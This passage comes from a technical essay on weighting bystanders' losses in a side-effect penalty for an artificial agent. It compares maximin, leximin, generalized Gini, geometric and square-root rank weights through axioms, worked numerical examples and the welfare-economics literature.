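| Largest loss plus 0.1 times the mean | 1.025, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025 | 10.93 | 10.3 | 10.82 |
| The two largest losses only | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 9.45 |
| Classical Gini weights | 7/16, 5/16, 3/16, 1/16 | 9.44 | 4.88 | 9.39 |
| Geometric weights, halving | 8/15, 4/15, 2/15, 1/15 | 9.53 | 5.73 | 9.48 |

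Only maximin puts C first. C's largest loss is 0.1 lower than B's but its mean is 6.225 higher, so the third family would also put C first if its multiple of the mean were below about 0.016. Putting a positive weight on every rank fixes the first defect, however small the weights are, but fixing the second requires weights of a reasonable size.

The classical Gini weight at rank k is (2(n − k) + 1)/n². *A Class of Acceptable and Practical Social Welfare Orderings with Variable Population* (Sakamoto and Mori, 2021) places it in a family with a single parameter p, whose weight for losses is ((n − k + 1)ᵖ − (n − k)ᵖ)/nᵖ. Setting p = 2 gives the classical weights, under which the welfare of an income distribution is its mean times (1 − G), where G is the Gini coefficient. At p = 1 the weights are equal, and as p grows they approach those of maximin.

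Sakamoto and Mori also point out a weakness of geometric weights. Doubling the population can change how two outcomes compare, even if the proportion of people at each loss level stays the same. Suppose each weight is half the one before. With two people, losses of (8, 6) and (9, 4) both give a penalty of 7.33. When the population doubles, the penalties become 7.6 for (8, 8, 6, 6) and 8 for (9, 9, 4, 4), because the worse-hit half's share of the weight rises from 2/3 to 12/15. Classical Gini weights avoid this problem because that share is 3/4 for two people and (7 + 5)/16, also 3/4, for four.

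Penalising the k largest losses passes the test only if k grows in proportion to the population. If a designer sets k to 2 for a small test environment and keeps that value when the agent moves to a crowded street, the penalty becomes much more like maximin.

### The largest sum over all assignments

When the weights are non-increasing, we can also describe the rank-weighted penalty without sorting the losses. It is the largest weighted sum of losses over all ways of assigning the n weights to the n bystanders.

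To see why, suppose that person i loses more than person j but has the smaller weight. Swapping their weights changes the sum by (wⱼ − wᵢ)(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ), where wᵢ and wⱼ are the weights before the swap. Both factors are positive, so the sum increases. Repeating such swaps eventually puts the largest weight on the largest loss, the second-largest weight on the second-largest loss, and so on, and the resulting sum is the rank-weighted penalty.

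Each assignment gives every person a fixed weight, so the sum is a linear function of the losses. The largest of several linear functions is convex, meaning the penalty for a blend of two lists of losses is never more than the same blend of their penalties. For example, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, losses of (10, 0) and (0, 10) each have a penalty of 6.67, while their halfway blend, (5, 5), has a penalty of 5.

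Because the penalty is convex, a policy that no small change improves is the best one overall, provided the agent can blend policies, for instance by choosing between them at random. Convexity also makes linear programming possible when the transition function is known. The penalty is no longer convex if the weights increase anywhere down the list.

D'Aspremont and Gevers describe the wider family of rules that take a worst case over weights. For three people, the lists of non-negative weights that sum to 1 form a triangle. The mean corresponds to the point at its centre and maximin to the whole triangle. A generalized Gini function with three different weights corresponds to a hexagon, whose corners are the six ways of assigning those weights to the three people. Other convex regions inside the triangle also define rules. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the central theorem to Gilboa and Schmeidler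 (1989) and its adaptation to social choice to Ben-Porath and colleagues (1997). By this theorem, a ranking satisfies weak Pareto, continuity, convexity and the comparability condition from the previous section if and only if it takes a worst case over some such region. D'Aspremont and Gevers call the outcome "an embarrassment of riches" and use further axioms to narrow it down.

### Why the weights have to be fixed

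Weymark's axioms pick out the rules with one fixed weight for each rank. The ranking must be an ordering and satisfy continuity and anonymity, all as defined in the previous section. It must also satisfy two axioms, which for losses are as follows.

- Weak independence: if x, y and z all list losses from largest to smallest, then x ≽ y if and only if x + z ≽ y + z.
- Pigou-Dalton: moving an amount of loss from a worse-hit to a less-hit person, without reversing their order, gives a plan that is at least as good.

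Weak independence is the most important condition. Bossert and Dutta use a version of it for changes in welfare and call it weak independence of income source, because z can stand for a second source of income. For losses, z can stand for a second source of harm. Suppose that a delivery robot blocks the pavement and also makes noise, and that under every route the order of people from most to least affected is the same for both problems. If each person's exposure to noise is the same under all routes, the designer can compare routes by the blocked pavement alone.

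Together with strong Pareto, the axioms lead to fixed weights in a few steps. Plan B is the sum of two simple lists:

(10, 1, 1, 0) = 9·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 1·(1, 1, 1, 0).

By continuity and strong Pareto, there are numbers e₁ and e₃ between 0 and 1 such that (1, 0, 0, 0) is exactly as bad as a loss of e₁ for everyone, and (1, 1, 1, 0) is exactly as bad as a loss of e₃ for everyone.

Weak independence lets us multiply such an equality by any positive number. Adding (1, 0, 0, 0) to both sides of the original equality, and separately adding e₁ for everyone to both sides, gives two equalities that together show that (2, 0, 0, 0) is as bad as a loss of 2e₁ for everyone. Repeating this gives all whole multiples, dividing gives the fractions, and continuity gives the remaining positive numbers. So 9·(1, 0, 0, 0) is as bad as a loss of 9e₁ for everyone.

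The two parts can now be replaced one at a time. Weak independence guarantees that replacing one part leaves the total equally bad, because the other part lists its losses in the same order. Plan B is therefore as bad as a loss of 9e₁ + e₃ for everyone. Any sorted list with four losses breaks up in the same way, and its equivalent equal loss is

e₁(ℓ₍₁₎ − ℓ₍₂₎) + e₂(ℓ₍₂₎ − ℓ₍₃₎) + e₃(ℓ₍₃₎ − ℓ₍₄₎) + ℓ₍₄₎,

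where e₂ does for (1, 1, 0, 0) what e₁ and e₃ do for the other lists. Collecting terms gives the weights e₁, e₂ − e₁, e₃ − e₂ and 1 − e₃. They are the same for every plan, because they depend only on how bad the simple lists are. In the running example e₁ is 8/15 and e₃ is 14/15, so plan B comes to 72/15 + 14/15 = 5.73, as before.

Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive. Moving one unit of loss from rank k to rank k + 1 changes the penalty by wₖ₊₁ − wₖ. Pigou-Dalton requires this change to be zero or negative, so the weights never increase with rank.

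Without the restriction to lists in the same order, the axiom would allow only the plain sum. By anonymity, losses of (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally bad. Adding (1, 0) to both would then make (2, 0) as bad as (1, 1), and repeating such steps would rule out everything but the plain sum. But adding (1, 0) increases the loss of the person already worse hit in the first case and evens out the losses in the second, so someone who cares about inequality has good reason to reject the unrestricted axiom.

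Even the weak version of the axiom rules out summing the squares of the losses, which is a sensible way to be averse to inequality. As the previous section showed, the sum of squares ranks (3, 2.5) above (4, 0) but reverses this ranking when everyone loses another 10.

### Ebert's route, and what each condition contributes

Ebert (1988), in *Rawls and Bentham reconciled*, derived rank weights from strong Pareto, continuity, the comparability condition (which Ebert calls co-cardinality) and a new independence property, which later authors call rank-separability. Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality*, defines it as the requirement that a rule ignore every rank at which two plans have the same loss. For example, the ranking of (10, 5, 1) and (10, 4, 2) must stay the same if the largest loss in both changes from 10 to 20.

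Rank-separability is weaker than ordinary separability because it applies only when the fixed loss stays at the same rank. Changing the 10 to 0 moves it from the first rank to the last, so the axiom no longer applies to the comparison.

With three or more bystanders, strong Pareto, continuity and rank-separability already lead to a sum with one term for each rank, though each term may still be a nonlinear function of the loss at that rank. The comparability condition makes each term linear, so the loss at each rank is multiplied by a constant weight. Ebert's conditions allow the weights to be larger for less-hit bystanders, and Ebert notes that some members of the class almost coincide with rank dictatorship, in which the person at one rank decides everything. D'Aspremont and Gevers report that adding Pigou-Dalton removes the rules that favour less-hit bystanders and leaves the generalized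 Gini functions with positive weights.

Two of these conditions are open to doubt. If we drop continuity and keep the rest, we get what Sakamoto calls generalized leximin. It divides the ranks into groups and compares weighted sums one group at a time, moving to the next group only if the sums are equal. With four bystanders, such a rule might compare two-thirds of the largest loss plus one-third of the second-largest, and consider the other two losses only in a tie. Leximin is the case with one rank per group, and an ordinary rank-weighted penalty with positive weights is the case with a single group.

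The comparability condition is harder to justify for losses, where zero has a meaning of its own. Sakamoto's 2021 paper raises a more general objection, that the condition does not distinguish a change of units from a real change in how people are doing. At an exchange rate of 100 yen to the dollar, 100 yen and 1 dollar are the same income, and a rule that applies a curved function g to dollars can apply g(0.01u) to yen and give the same results. Redefining the conditions to allow for such changes of units admits rank-weighted sums of a curved function of each person's welfare. For losses, this would be a penalty such as Σ wₖℓ₍ₖ₎², in which a loss counts for more both because it is large and because it is larger than other people's. That seems reasonable, but the designer then has to choose the curve as well as the weights.

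### Only the mean and the worst

Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, characterize the third family in the table, the largest loss plus a multiple of the mean. They start from four axioms: a weak Suppes-Sen principle, which concerns outcomes that are better for everyone when people's positions may be exchanged; the Pigou-Dalton principle; continuity; and a composite transfer principle, which concerns certain combinations of transfers. A ranking satisfies all four exactly when it depends only on the mean and the minimum of people's utilities, in a continuous and monotone way. The comparability condition then narrows these rankings to weighted averages of the mean and the minimum or, for losses, of the mean loss and the largest loss.

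Such a penalty is attractive because the designer has only one number to choose, but it ignores inequality among everyone except the worst-hit person. Losses of (10, 9, 1, 0) and (10, 4, 3, 3) have the same mean and the same maximum, so every penalty in this family scores them equally. The geometric weights give penalties of 7.87 and 7, which makes the second preferable. If the second-largest loss among bystanders is often nearly as serious as the largest, the designer should probably choose weights that continue to fall after the first rank.

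In *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, Schneider and Kim (2020) give a simpler axiomatization of the mixed rule and argue that the rule explains some observed judgements that standard theory cannot. One is a social version of the Allais paradox. In the original paradox, people's preference between two gambles changes when an outcome they share changes.

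### Giving up separability

For three or more people, a similar reversal happens with every generalized Gini function whose weights are positive and not all equal. For example, with three bystanders and weights of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, the agent can impose losses of either (5, 1) or (4, 2.7) on the first two, and the third bystander's loss is the same under both options.

| Third bystander's loss | Penalty for (5, 1) | Penalty for (4, 2.7) | Better option |
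|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (15 + 2 + 0)/6 = 2.83 | (12 + 5.4 + 0)/6 = 2.90 | (5, 1) |
| 10 | (30 + 10 + 1)/6 = 6.83 | (30 + 8 + 2.7)/6 = 6.78 | (4, 2.7) |

The third bystander's loss determines how the agent treats the other two, even though the agent's choice doesn't affect that loss. Choosing (4, 2.7) reduces one person's loss by 1 unit and increases the other's by 1.7. When the third loss is 0, these two people occupy the first two ranks, where a unit for the worse-hit person counts 1.5 times as much as a unit for the other. That is too little to justify the extra 1.7. When the third loss is 10, they move down to the second and third ranks, the ratio becomes 2, and the agent chooses (4, 2.7). The choice changes when the third loss passes 1.4.

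Deschamps and Gevers proved that separability and the other standard conditions leave only leximin and the weakly utilitarian rules. Sakamoto (2021) regards giving up separability as the reasonable response. On this view, the theorem is close to an impossibility result, because utilitarian rules ignore distribution and leximin ignores totals. Sakamoto and Mori add that a separable rule can give extra weight to people who are badly off but cannot take account of relative inequality. If a loss is bad partly because other people were spared it, a rule has to take account of other people's losses, including those the agent cannot change.

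This defends dependence on other people's losses in general better than it defends the reversal in the table. The third person's larger loss makes the agent more willing to even out the other two people's losses only because the ratio between neighbouring weights rises from 3:2 to 2:1. With weights in the proportions 6:2:1, the ratio would fall from 3:1 to 2:1, and the larger loss would make the agent less willing. It is hard to think of a moral reason for either effect.

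Geometric weights avoid this problem because the ratio between the weights of neighbouring ranks is always the same. A third person who loses more than both of the others, or less than both, then doesn't change which option is better, but a third person whose loss falls between theirs can. With weights in the proportions 4, 2 and 1, losses of (6, 1) are better than (5, 3.5) when the third person loses 0 or 10, but worse when the third person loses 4.

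There is also a theoretical argument for keeping separability. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) shows that weak dominance principles for risk and for individuals, together with its other axioms, imply a rule that is additive in both dimensions. Rank weights must therefore violate at least one of those assumptions.

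When outcomes are uncertain, a rank-weighted rule cannot always favor both the plan with the lower penalty in every outcome and the plan with the lower expected loss for every person. For example, one plan gives two bystanders losses of (10, 0) if a coin lands heads and (0, 10) if it lands tails, and another gives them (5.5, 5.5) either way. With weights of 2/3 on the larger loss and 1/3 on the smaller, the second plan has the lower penalty however the coin lands, 5.5 against 6.67. But each person's expected loss is lower under the first plan, 5 against 5.5. This conflict cannot arise if plans are ranked by the plain sum of expected losses.

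For an artificial agent, the more immediate objections are practical. In the table's example, the agent has to estimate the third bystander's loss before it can choose between actions that affect only the other two. An estimate of 1.2 leads to one choice and an estimate of 1.6 to the other.

The designer also has to decide who counts as a bystander, because under some weights, including an unaffected person can reverse the ranking of two outcomes. Suppose the penalty uses classical Gini weights and counts only the two people affected. The weights are in the proportion 3 to 1, so losses of (4, 3) have a weighted total of 15 and are better than losses of (5, 1), which total 16. If the designer adds one unaffected person with a loss of 0, the proportions become 5, 3 and 1. Now (5, 1, 0) totals 28 and is better than (4, 3, 0), which totals 29. Geometric weights avoid this reversal, because people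 with no losses take the last ranks and don't change the ratios between the weights above them.

So geometric weights fail when the population doubles, and classical Gini weights fail when unaffected people join it. Weights proportional to √k − √(k − 1) at rank k pass both tests. The first four are in the proportions 1, 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. These don't depend on how many people follow, so adding people with no losses changes nothing. Doubling the population preserves the proportions, since the first two weights add up to 1.41 and the next two to 0.59, the same proportion as 1 to 0.41.

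Any choice of unequal weights leaves some dependence on unaffected people, but the effect is limited. With the weights 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, the worse-hit of two people always gets 1.5, 2 or 3 times the weight of the other, depending on where the third person ranks. If sparing the worse-hit person one unit of harm adds less than 1.5 units to the other's harm, the agent should always do it, and if it adds more than 3 units, the agent should never do it. Between those limits, the decision depends on the third person's rank.

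That drawback is tolerable if it limits the priority of the worst-hit. A designer who wants to avoid it can sum the squared losses, as in the previous section, and give up the comparability condition instead.

### Zero and negative weights

Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive, so that a smaller loss at any rank lowers the penalty. If only the two largest losses have positive weight, (10, 9, 9, 9) and (10, 9, 0, 0) have the same penalty, even though two more people lose 9 in the first case. This is maximin's first defect one rank further down, because the agent can impose losses on everyone else, up to the size of the second-largest loss, without increasing the penalty.

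Negative weights are worse, and a designer can introduce them without noticing. A natural way to write an inequality-averse penalty is to add a measure of inequality to the mean loss. The absolute Gini index is the average gap between all pairs of people, including each person paired with themselves, divided by two:

G = (1/2n²) ΣᵢΣⱼ |ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ|.

In terms of sorted losses, this equals Σₖ (n + 1 − 2k)ℓ₍ₖ₎/n², because the loss at rank k is the larger one in n − k pairs and the smaller one in k − 1. If the designer multiplies the index by a coefficient θ and adds it to the mean, the weight at rank k is

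wₖ = 1/n + θ(n + 1 − 2k)/n².

With θ = 1, these are the classical Gini weights. The weight on the least-harmed person is 1/n − θ(n − 1)/n², which is negative when θ exceeds n/(n − 1).

For four bystanders and θ = 2, the weights are 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and −1/8. They still decrease with rank, so Pigou-Dalton holds and the penalty is still convex. But plan B, with losses of (10, 1, 1, 0), has a penalty of 6.75, and raising the last person's loss from 0 to 1 lowers it to 6.625. The agent gains λ/8 by harming the only unharmed bystander, even though no bystander benefits. The penalty therefore rewards leveling down, whereas maximin is indifferent to it.

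The incentive can be hard to spot in tests. The agent has a reason to cause harm only when one person has lost less than everyone else, and a test environment in which most bystanders lose nothing may never produce that situation. In (10, 0, 0, 0), for example, harming one of the three unharmed people moves that person up to the second rank, where the weight is 3/8, so the penalty rises.

The threshold n/(n − 1) is 2 for two bystanders and 1.33 for four, and it approaches 1 as their number grows, so a coefficient of 1.2 is safe with five bystanders and unsafe with seven. Keeping θ between 0 and 1 makes every weight positive for any number of bystanders.

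## How much of the others' losses each rule still ignores

A rank-weighted penalty with positive weights counts every loss, but it may count some of them very little. If each weight is half the previous one, the twentieth-largest loss counts about two millionths as much as the largest. Two measures show how much a rule still ignores. The first is the exchange rate between bystanders, which is how much more each of the others may lose if the worst-hit person loses one unit less. The second is how much task reward the agent must gain before it harms another person.

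### Relief for one person against losses for all the others

Suppose the worst-hit bystander loses one unit less, each of the other n − 1 loses t more, and the order of the losses stays the same. The penalty then changes by

−w₁ + t(w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ),

so the rule accepts the change if t is at most w₁/(w₂ + … + wₙ). If the order changes, the limit can only be lower, because the penalty is convex.

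Leximin doesn't limit how much the others can lose in total to reduce the worst-hit person's loss, provided each of them loses less than that person originally did. If one person loses 10 and 99 others lose nothing, leximin allows each of the 99 to lose 9.99, about 989 units in total, to reduce the one person's loss from 10 to 9.

With geometric weights, where each weight is r times the one before, the others' weights add up to r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹ times the first. This is less than r/(1 − r) for any number of people, so to spare the worst-off person one unit of loss, the rule always accepts an extra loss of (1 − r)/r for each of the others. When r = 1/2, that is one full unit each. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne (2009, *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*) call this rule the geometric Gini and use it as an example of a rule that protects one person against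 any number of small losses to others without giving that person absolute priority.

With classical Gini weights, the first weight is (2n − 1)/n² and the others add up to (n − 1)²/n². The limit is therefore (2n − 1)/(n − 1)², or roughly 2/n for large n. The table gives the largest extra loss that one unit of relief can justify imposing on each of the others. The square-root weights are √k − √(k − 1) at rank k, as in the previous section.

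| Rule | 4 bystanders | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss plus 0.1 times the mean | 13.7 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| Halving weights | 1.14 | 1.002 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Square-root weights | 1 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| Classical Gini weights | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| Mean | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 0.0010 |

Multiplying by the number of other people gives the total extra loss each rule allows to spare the worst-hit person one unit. With 1,000 bystanders, halving weights allow 999 units, square-root weights about 33, classical Gini weights about 2 and the mean 1. The classical Gini total stays close to 2 however many people there are, so in a large group it protects the worst-hit person little more than the mean does.

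The first row of the table is misleading if two people are equally badly hit. Relieving one of them leaves the largest loss unchanged, so only the mean changes. With 100 bystanders, one unit of relief then justifies only about 0.01 of extra loss for each of the 98 people who lose less, instead of about 10. Halving weights avoid this problem because, if K people tie for the largest loss, relieving one of them gets the weight of rank K, which is at least the total weight of everyone after rank K.

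Halving weights have a different weakness when many people have intermediate losses. Suppose one person loses 10, twenty people lose 5 and a thousand lose nothing. The thousand occupy ranks 22 to 1,021, and together they have about a millionth of the worst-hit person's weight. Under this rule, sparing the worst-hit person 0.00001 would justify raising each of their losses from 0 to 4.9. This is far worse than plan C, which spared the worst-hit person 0.1.

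Asheim and Zuber (2018), in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*, acknowledge this drawback for every rule of this kind whose weights have a finite sum as the population grows. Such a rule violates a condition due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which requires that if enough people each suffer a very large loss, their losses outweigh a slight gain to one person. Classical Gini weights can also give too little weight to others' losses, though the problem is less severe. With 100 bystanders, the ten least-hit people together have a weight of 0.01, about half the weight of the worst-hit person.

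### The price of one more victim

Now suppose that m of 100 bystanders each lose L and the rest lose nothing. The penalty is L times the sum of the first m weights:

- Maximin: L, for every m from 1 to 100.
- Halving weights: L(1 − 2⁻ᵐ), leaving out a negligible correction.
- Classical Gini weights: L(1 − (1 − m/100)²).
- Mean: Lm/100.

| Penalty as a multiple of L | 1 victim | 2 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
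| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving weights | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Square-root weights | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Classical Gini weights | 0.0199 | 0.0396 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The agent harms one more person if doing so earns more task reward than the added penalty, λLw₍ₘ₊₁₎. Under maximin, victims after the first add nothing to the penalty. Under halving weights, each victim adds half as much as the one before, so the eleventh adds about a thousandth of what the first did. In double-precision arithmetic, the computed penalty stops changing after about 54 victims. Under classical Gini weights, the added penalty falls much more gradually. The eleventh victim adds 90 per cent as much as the first, the fifty-first about half as much, and the hundredth only 0.5 per cent as much. Under the mean, every victim adds the same amount.

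The weights sum to 1 under every rule in the table, so the penalty for harming all 100 people is always λL, which makes the rules hard to compare at the same λ. If the designer instead sets λ separately for each rule, so that the penalty for harming the first person equals ten extra steps, the penalty for harming all 100 is 10 steps under maximin, 20 under halving weights, 100 under square-root weights, about 503 under classical Gini weights and 1,000 under the mean. With halving weights, a shortcut that saves 21 steps is then worth taking even if it harms everybody.

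Leximin ranks plans without giving them a numerical penalty, so it doesn't set an amount of task reward that would justify another victim. If each victim loses L and nobody else loses anything, it always ranks the plan with fewer victims higher. If the agent applies leximin only among policies that reach a minimum task reward, it adds a victim only when it can't reach that minimum otherwise.

The penalty for harming the first person may also depend on how many unaffected people the designer counts. If one person loses L and everyone else loses nothing, the penalties are as follows.

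| Penalty as a multiple of L | 10 bystanders | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halving weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square-root weights | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.032 |
| Classical Gini weights | 0.19 | 0.0199 | 0.0020 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A designer might choose λ in a test with ten people and then let the agent count all 1,000 people in a railway station. Under classical Gini weights, the penalty for harming one person would then be about 95 times smaller than in the test, even though the harm is the same and only the number of unharmed people has grown.

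The designer can correct this by multiplying λ by n for the mean and the classical Gini weights, or by √n for the square-root weights. The penalty for the first victim then stays the same as n grows, or nearly the same in the Gini case. But multiplying the whole penalty by a constant doesn't change how it ranks the bystanders' losses, so the trade-offs between people don't change either. With 1,000 bystanders, the classical Gini rule still treats one unit of relief for the worst-hit person as equivalent to only 0.002 units for each of the others.

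### The aggregation dilemma

Halving weights protect one person against a crowd but give very little weight to the losses of most people in it. Classical Gini weights count the crowd's losses but hardly protect the one person. Better weights cannot fully remove this conflict.

A case from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon gives a good reason to want the protection. Jones is trapped under electrical equipment in a television station and is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching. Under a rule that adds up losses with fixed positive weights per person, the losses of enough viewers would outweigh Jones's pain.

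Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, consider the condition that tiny gains to well-off people can never justify a much larger sacrifice by the worst-off, however many people gain. They combine it with replication invariance, which extends the doubling test from the previous section to any number of copies of each bystander. Sakamoto (2025) reports in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* that only refinements of maximin satisfy these two conditions together with weak Pareto and Pigou-Dalton. Under any such rule, including leximin, a plan with a smaller largest loss is better.

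The proof works by copying people and repeating a small trade many times. Suppose the designer accepts that sparing one of the worst-hit people a loss of 0.5 justifies an extra loss of 0.01 for each of the least-hit people, however many there are. Take plan C, with losses of (9.9, 9, 9, 9), and an improved version of plan B, with losses of (10, 0, 0, 0). Now make 5,000 copies of every person.

In the improved plan B, 5,000 people lose 10 and 15,000 lose nothing. The first step lowers the loss of one of the 5,000 by 0.5 and adds 0.01 to the loss of each of the 15,000. The second step uses Pigou-Dalton transfers to share that reduction equally among the 5,000, so each of their losses falls by 0.0001. By assumption, neither step makes things worse. Repeating the two steps gives the following losses.

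| Plan | Loss of each of the 5,000 | Loss of each of the 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 round | 9.9999 | 0.01 |
| After 901 rounds | 9.9099 | 9.01 |
| Copies of plan C | 9.9 | 9 |

By transitivity, the plan after 901 rounds is at least as good as the one at the start. Everybody loses less under the copies of plan C than under that later plan, so the copies are better still by weak Pareto. By replication invariance, the same ranking holds for four people, so plan C is better than (10, 0, 0, 0). By strong Pareto, plan C is also better than the original plan B.

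The designer began with a trade that looked moderate and ended up with the ranking that made maximin unattractive. The copies make this possible, because half a unit of relief shared among 5,000 people is almost nothing for each of them, while each of the 15,000 loses the full 0.01 in every round. If C's largest loss were 9.999 instead of 9.9, the same argument would work with more copies.

*Population-Adjusted Egalitarianism* (2018) starts from the view that the best-off should make a limited sacrifice for a large enough number of worst-off people, and shows that a consistency requirement again leads to egalitarian criteria.

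### Giving up replication invariance

Halving weights accept every step in the table except the return to four people. For the original four people, they rank B well above C. With six copies of each person, B's penalty is still slightly lower, at 9.86 against 9.89 for C. With seven copies, B's penalty is 9.93 and C's is 9.89, so the ranking reverses. A penalty that gives a sensible result with four bystanders can therefore behave almost like maximin with 28.

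Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance very plausible and doubt that dropping it is a promising solution, although they note that the same inequality might be more alarming in a large population because more people are disadvantaged. Asheim and Zuber are less attached to it, particularly when population size can vary. For a side-effect penalty, I think replication invariance matters more for testing than as a moral principle, because without it the designer has to test the penalty with as many bystanders as the agent will meet.

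Asheim and Zuber also identify which weights avoid the dilemma in its weakest form, which uses two requirements, stated here for losses. Minimal aggregation requires that, for at least one population size, a small enough extra loss for one person is acceptable if everyone else gains enough. Minimal non-aggregation requires that, for some fixed amounts, reducing a worst-hit person's loss by the larger amount justifies adding the smaller amount to the losses of any number of least-hit people. It applies only if the worst-hit person is very badly off and the least-hit people are sufficiently well off.

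Maximin violates minimal aggregation. Other replication-invariant rank weights violate minimal non-aggregation. A rule can meet both requirements if its weights depend only on rank and not on population size, apart from a common scale factor. Asheim and Zuber proved that such a rule does so exactly when the second weight is positive and each weight is at least some fixed positive fraction of the sum of all later weights.

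The last condition is needed because many people may tie for the largest loss. If a hundred people are equally badly hit, relief for one of them gets the weight for rank 100. With weights of 1/k² at rank k, that weight is 1/10,000, while the later weights add up to about 1/100 in a very large population. One unit of relief then justifies a loss of only about 0.01 for each person after rank 100, and with a thousand people tied, only about 0.001. A finite sum of weights therefore isn't enough to stop the protection from vanishing. Geometric weights meet the condition because the ratio between a weight and the sum of the later ones never falls below (1 − r)/r.

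Because ties are possible, it also matters whether the helped person must be worst off before or after the gain. Sakamoto's printed definition of minimal non-aggregation requires the person to still be worst off after the gain. But the proofs help one of several people tied for worst off, who then loses less than the others in that group. The proofs therefore need the person to be worst off only before the gain, which is how Asheim and Zuber state Fleurbaey and Tungodden's axiom.

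The impossibility would not hold under the printed wording of minimal non-aggregation. If someone is still worst off after being helped, the largest loss must have fallen by the full amount of the relief. The largest loss plus a multiple of the mean loss would then satisfy minimal non-aggregation, and it also satisfies minimal aggregation, weak Pareto, Pigou-Dalton and replication invariance. Under the wording that the proofs need, this rule fails minimal non-aggregation because helping one of two people tied for the largest loss leaves the largest loss unchanged.

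### Counting people or counting shares of the population

Minimal aggregation is too weak to be much use to a designer, since it need only hold for one population size. Sakamoto therefore considers two stronger principles that apply to every sufficiently large population:

- Quantitative aggregation: there is a number m such that large enough gains to m or more people justify a small loss to one person.
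- Ratio aggregation: there is a share of the population, such as half, such that large enough gains to at least that share justify a small loss to one person.

In both cases the sizes of the gains and the loss are fixed in advance. Under the first principle, ten people are enough whether there are a hundred bystanders or a million. It conflicts with minimal non-aggregation and weak Pareto, even without replication invariance or Pigou-Dalton.

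Suppose that relieving one very badly hit person by 4 units justifies one more unit of loss for each of any number of others, and that sparing ten people 50 units each justifies one more unit of loss for one person. Suppose also that 51 people lose 200 units each and 2,550 people lose nothing. If we relieve the 51 people one at a time by 4 units, each time adding one unit to the loss of everyone in the larger group, the 51 end up losing 196 each and the 2,550 end up losing 51 each.

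The next step divides the 2,550 people into 255 groups of ten and spares each person 50 units. In exchange, each of the 51 badly hit people takes one extra unit for each of five groups, or five units in total. The badly hit people now lose 201 units each and the others lose 1. Each step was acceptable on its own, but together they leave everybody one unit worse off than at the start.

Ratio aggregation blocks this particular construction. If the required share is half the population, there can be at most two groups that don't overlap, so the agent cannot offset 255 separate sacrifices by benefiting a different group each time. Sakamoto shows that ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation are compatible with anonymity, strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton. The conflict returns if replication invariance is also required.

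The paper also characterizes leximin in a new way, replacing Hammond equity with a condition called strong non-aggregation. Under this condition, for every amount of relief, however small, there is some smaller sacrifice that any number of people should make to give one person that relief, provided they remain better off than that person. The condition has no poverty threshold, and the person helped need not be the worst off. Sakamoto proves that leximin is the only ranking of plans for the same population that satisfies strong non-aggregation, anonymity, strong Pareto and replication invariance. The proof assumes transitivity but not that every pair of plans is comparable.

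Because strong non-aggregation allows relief of any size, the proof does not need Pigou-Dalton to divide the relief up. It can again show that Plan C, (9.9, 9, 9, 9), is better than (10, 0, 0, 0). Suppose 0.05 of relief for one person justifies an extra loss of 0.001 for everyone better off. We can make 9,100 copies of (10, 0, 0, 0) and relieve each of the 9,100 worst-hit people once. Their losses fall to 9.95, while everyone else's rise to 9.1. Plan C is better for all of them, with losses of 9.9 and 9. If the permitted sacrifice were a million times smaller, a million times as many copies would be enough.

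This argument is more revealing than Hammond's theorem, because Hammond equity already assumes unlimited priority between two people. Strong non-aggregation allows the sacrifice to be tiny compared with the benefit, so someone could accept it without favoring leximin. But the condition has to hold at every level of loss and for every amount of relief, and replication invariance can then turn many tiny sacrifices into a huge one.

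### Sakamoto's objection to rank-discounting, and a threshold instead

Sakamoto doesn't think geometric weights are a good compromise. The paper examines rank-discounted rules, which divide the weight by a constant ρ greater than 1 at each successive rank and may also apply a curved function to each person's well-being. These rules violate ratio aggregation however close ρ is to 1. As the population grows, the first few ranks keep their weights, while the better-off half moves to ranks where the weights are almost zero.

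One example uses ρ = 1.01 and the square root of well-being. In one outcome, a million people have a well-being of 100 each. In another, one person has 90, 999 people have 100, and the remaining 999,000 have 300. The rule ranks the first outcome higher. The weight falls by about 1 per cent per rank, which reduces it to about 0.00005 of the worst-off person's weight after a thousand ranks. Together, the 999,000 people who gain 200 each have only about 0.5 per cent of the worst-off person's weight, so the ranking would be the same without the square root.

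This objection is strong for an agent that affects crowds but weaker for one that works in a home with four people. Lowering ρ does not solve the problem. With ρ = 1.01, one unit of relief justifies a loss of only 0.01 to each of the others, so the designer has given up most of the protection that made halving weights attractive.

Sakamoto's alternative gives extra weight to people below a threshold of well-being, and otherwise takes the average. For losses, it becomes

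μ · Σᵢ max(0, ℓᵢ − τ) + (1 − μ) · (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ,

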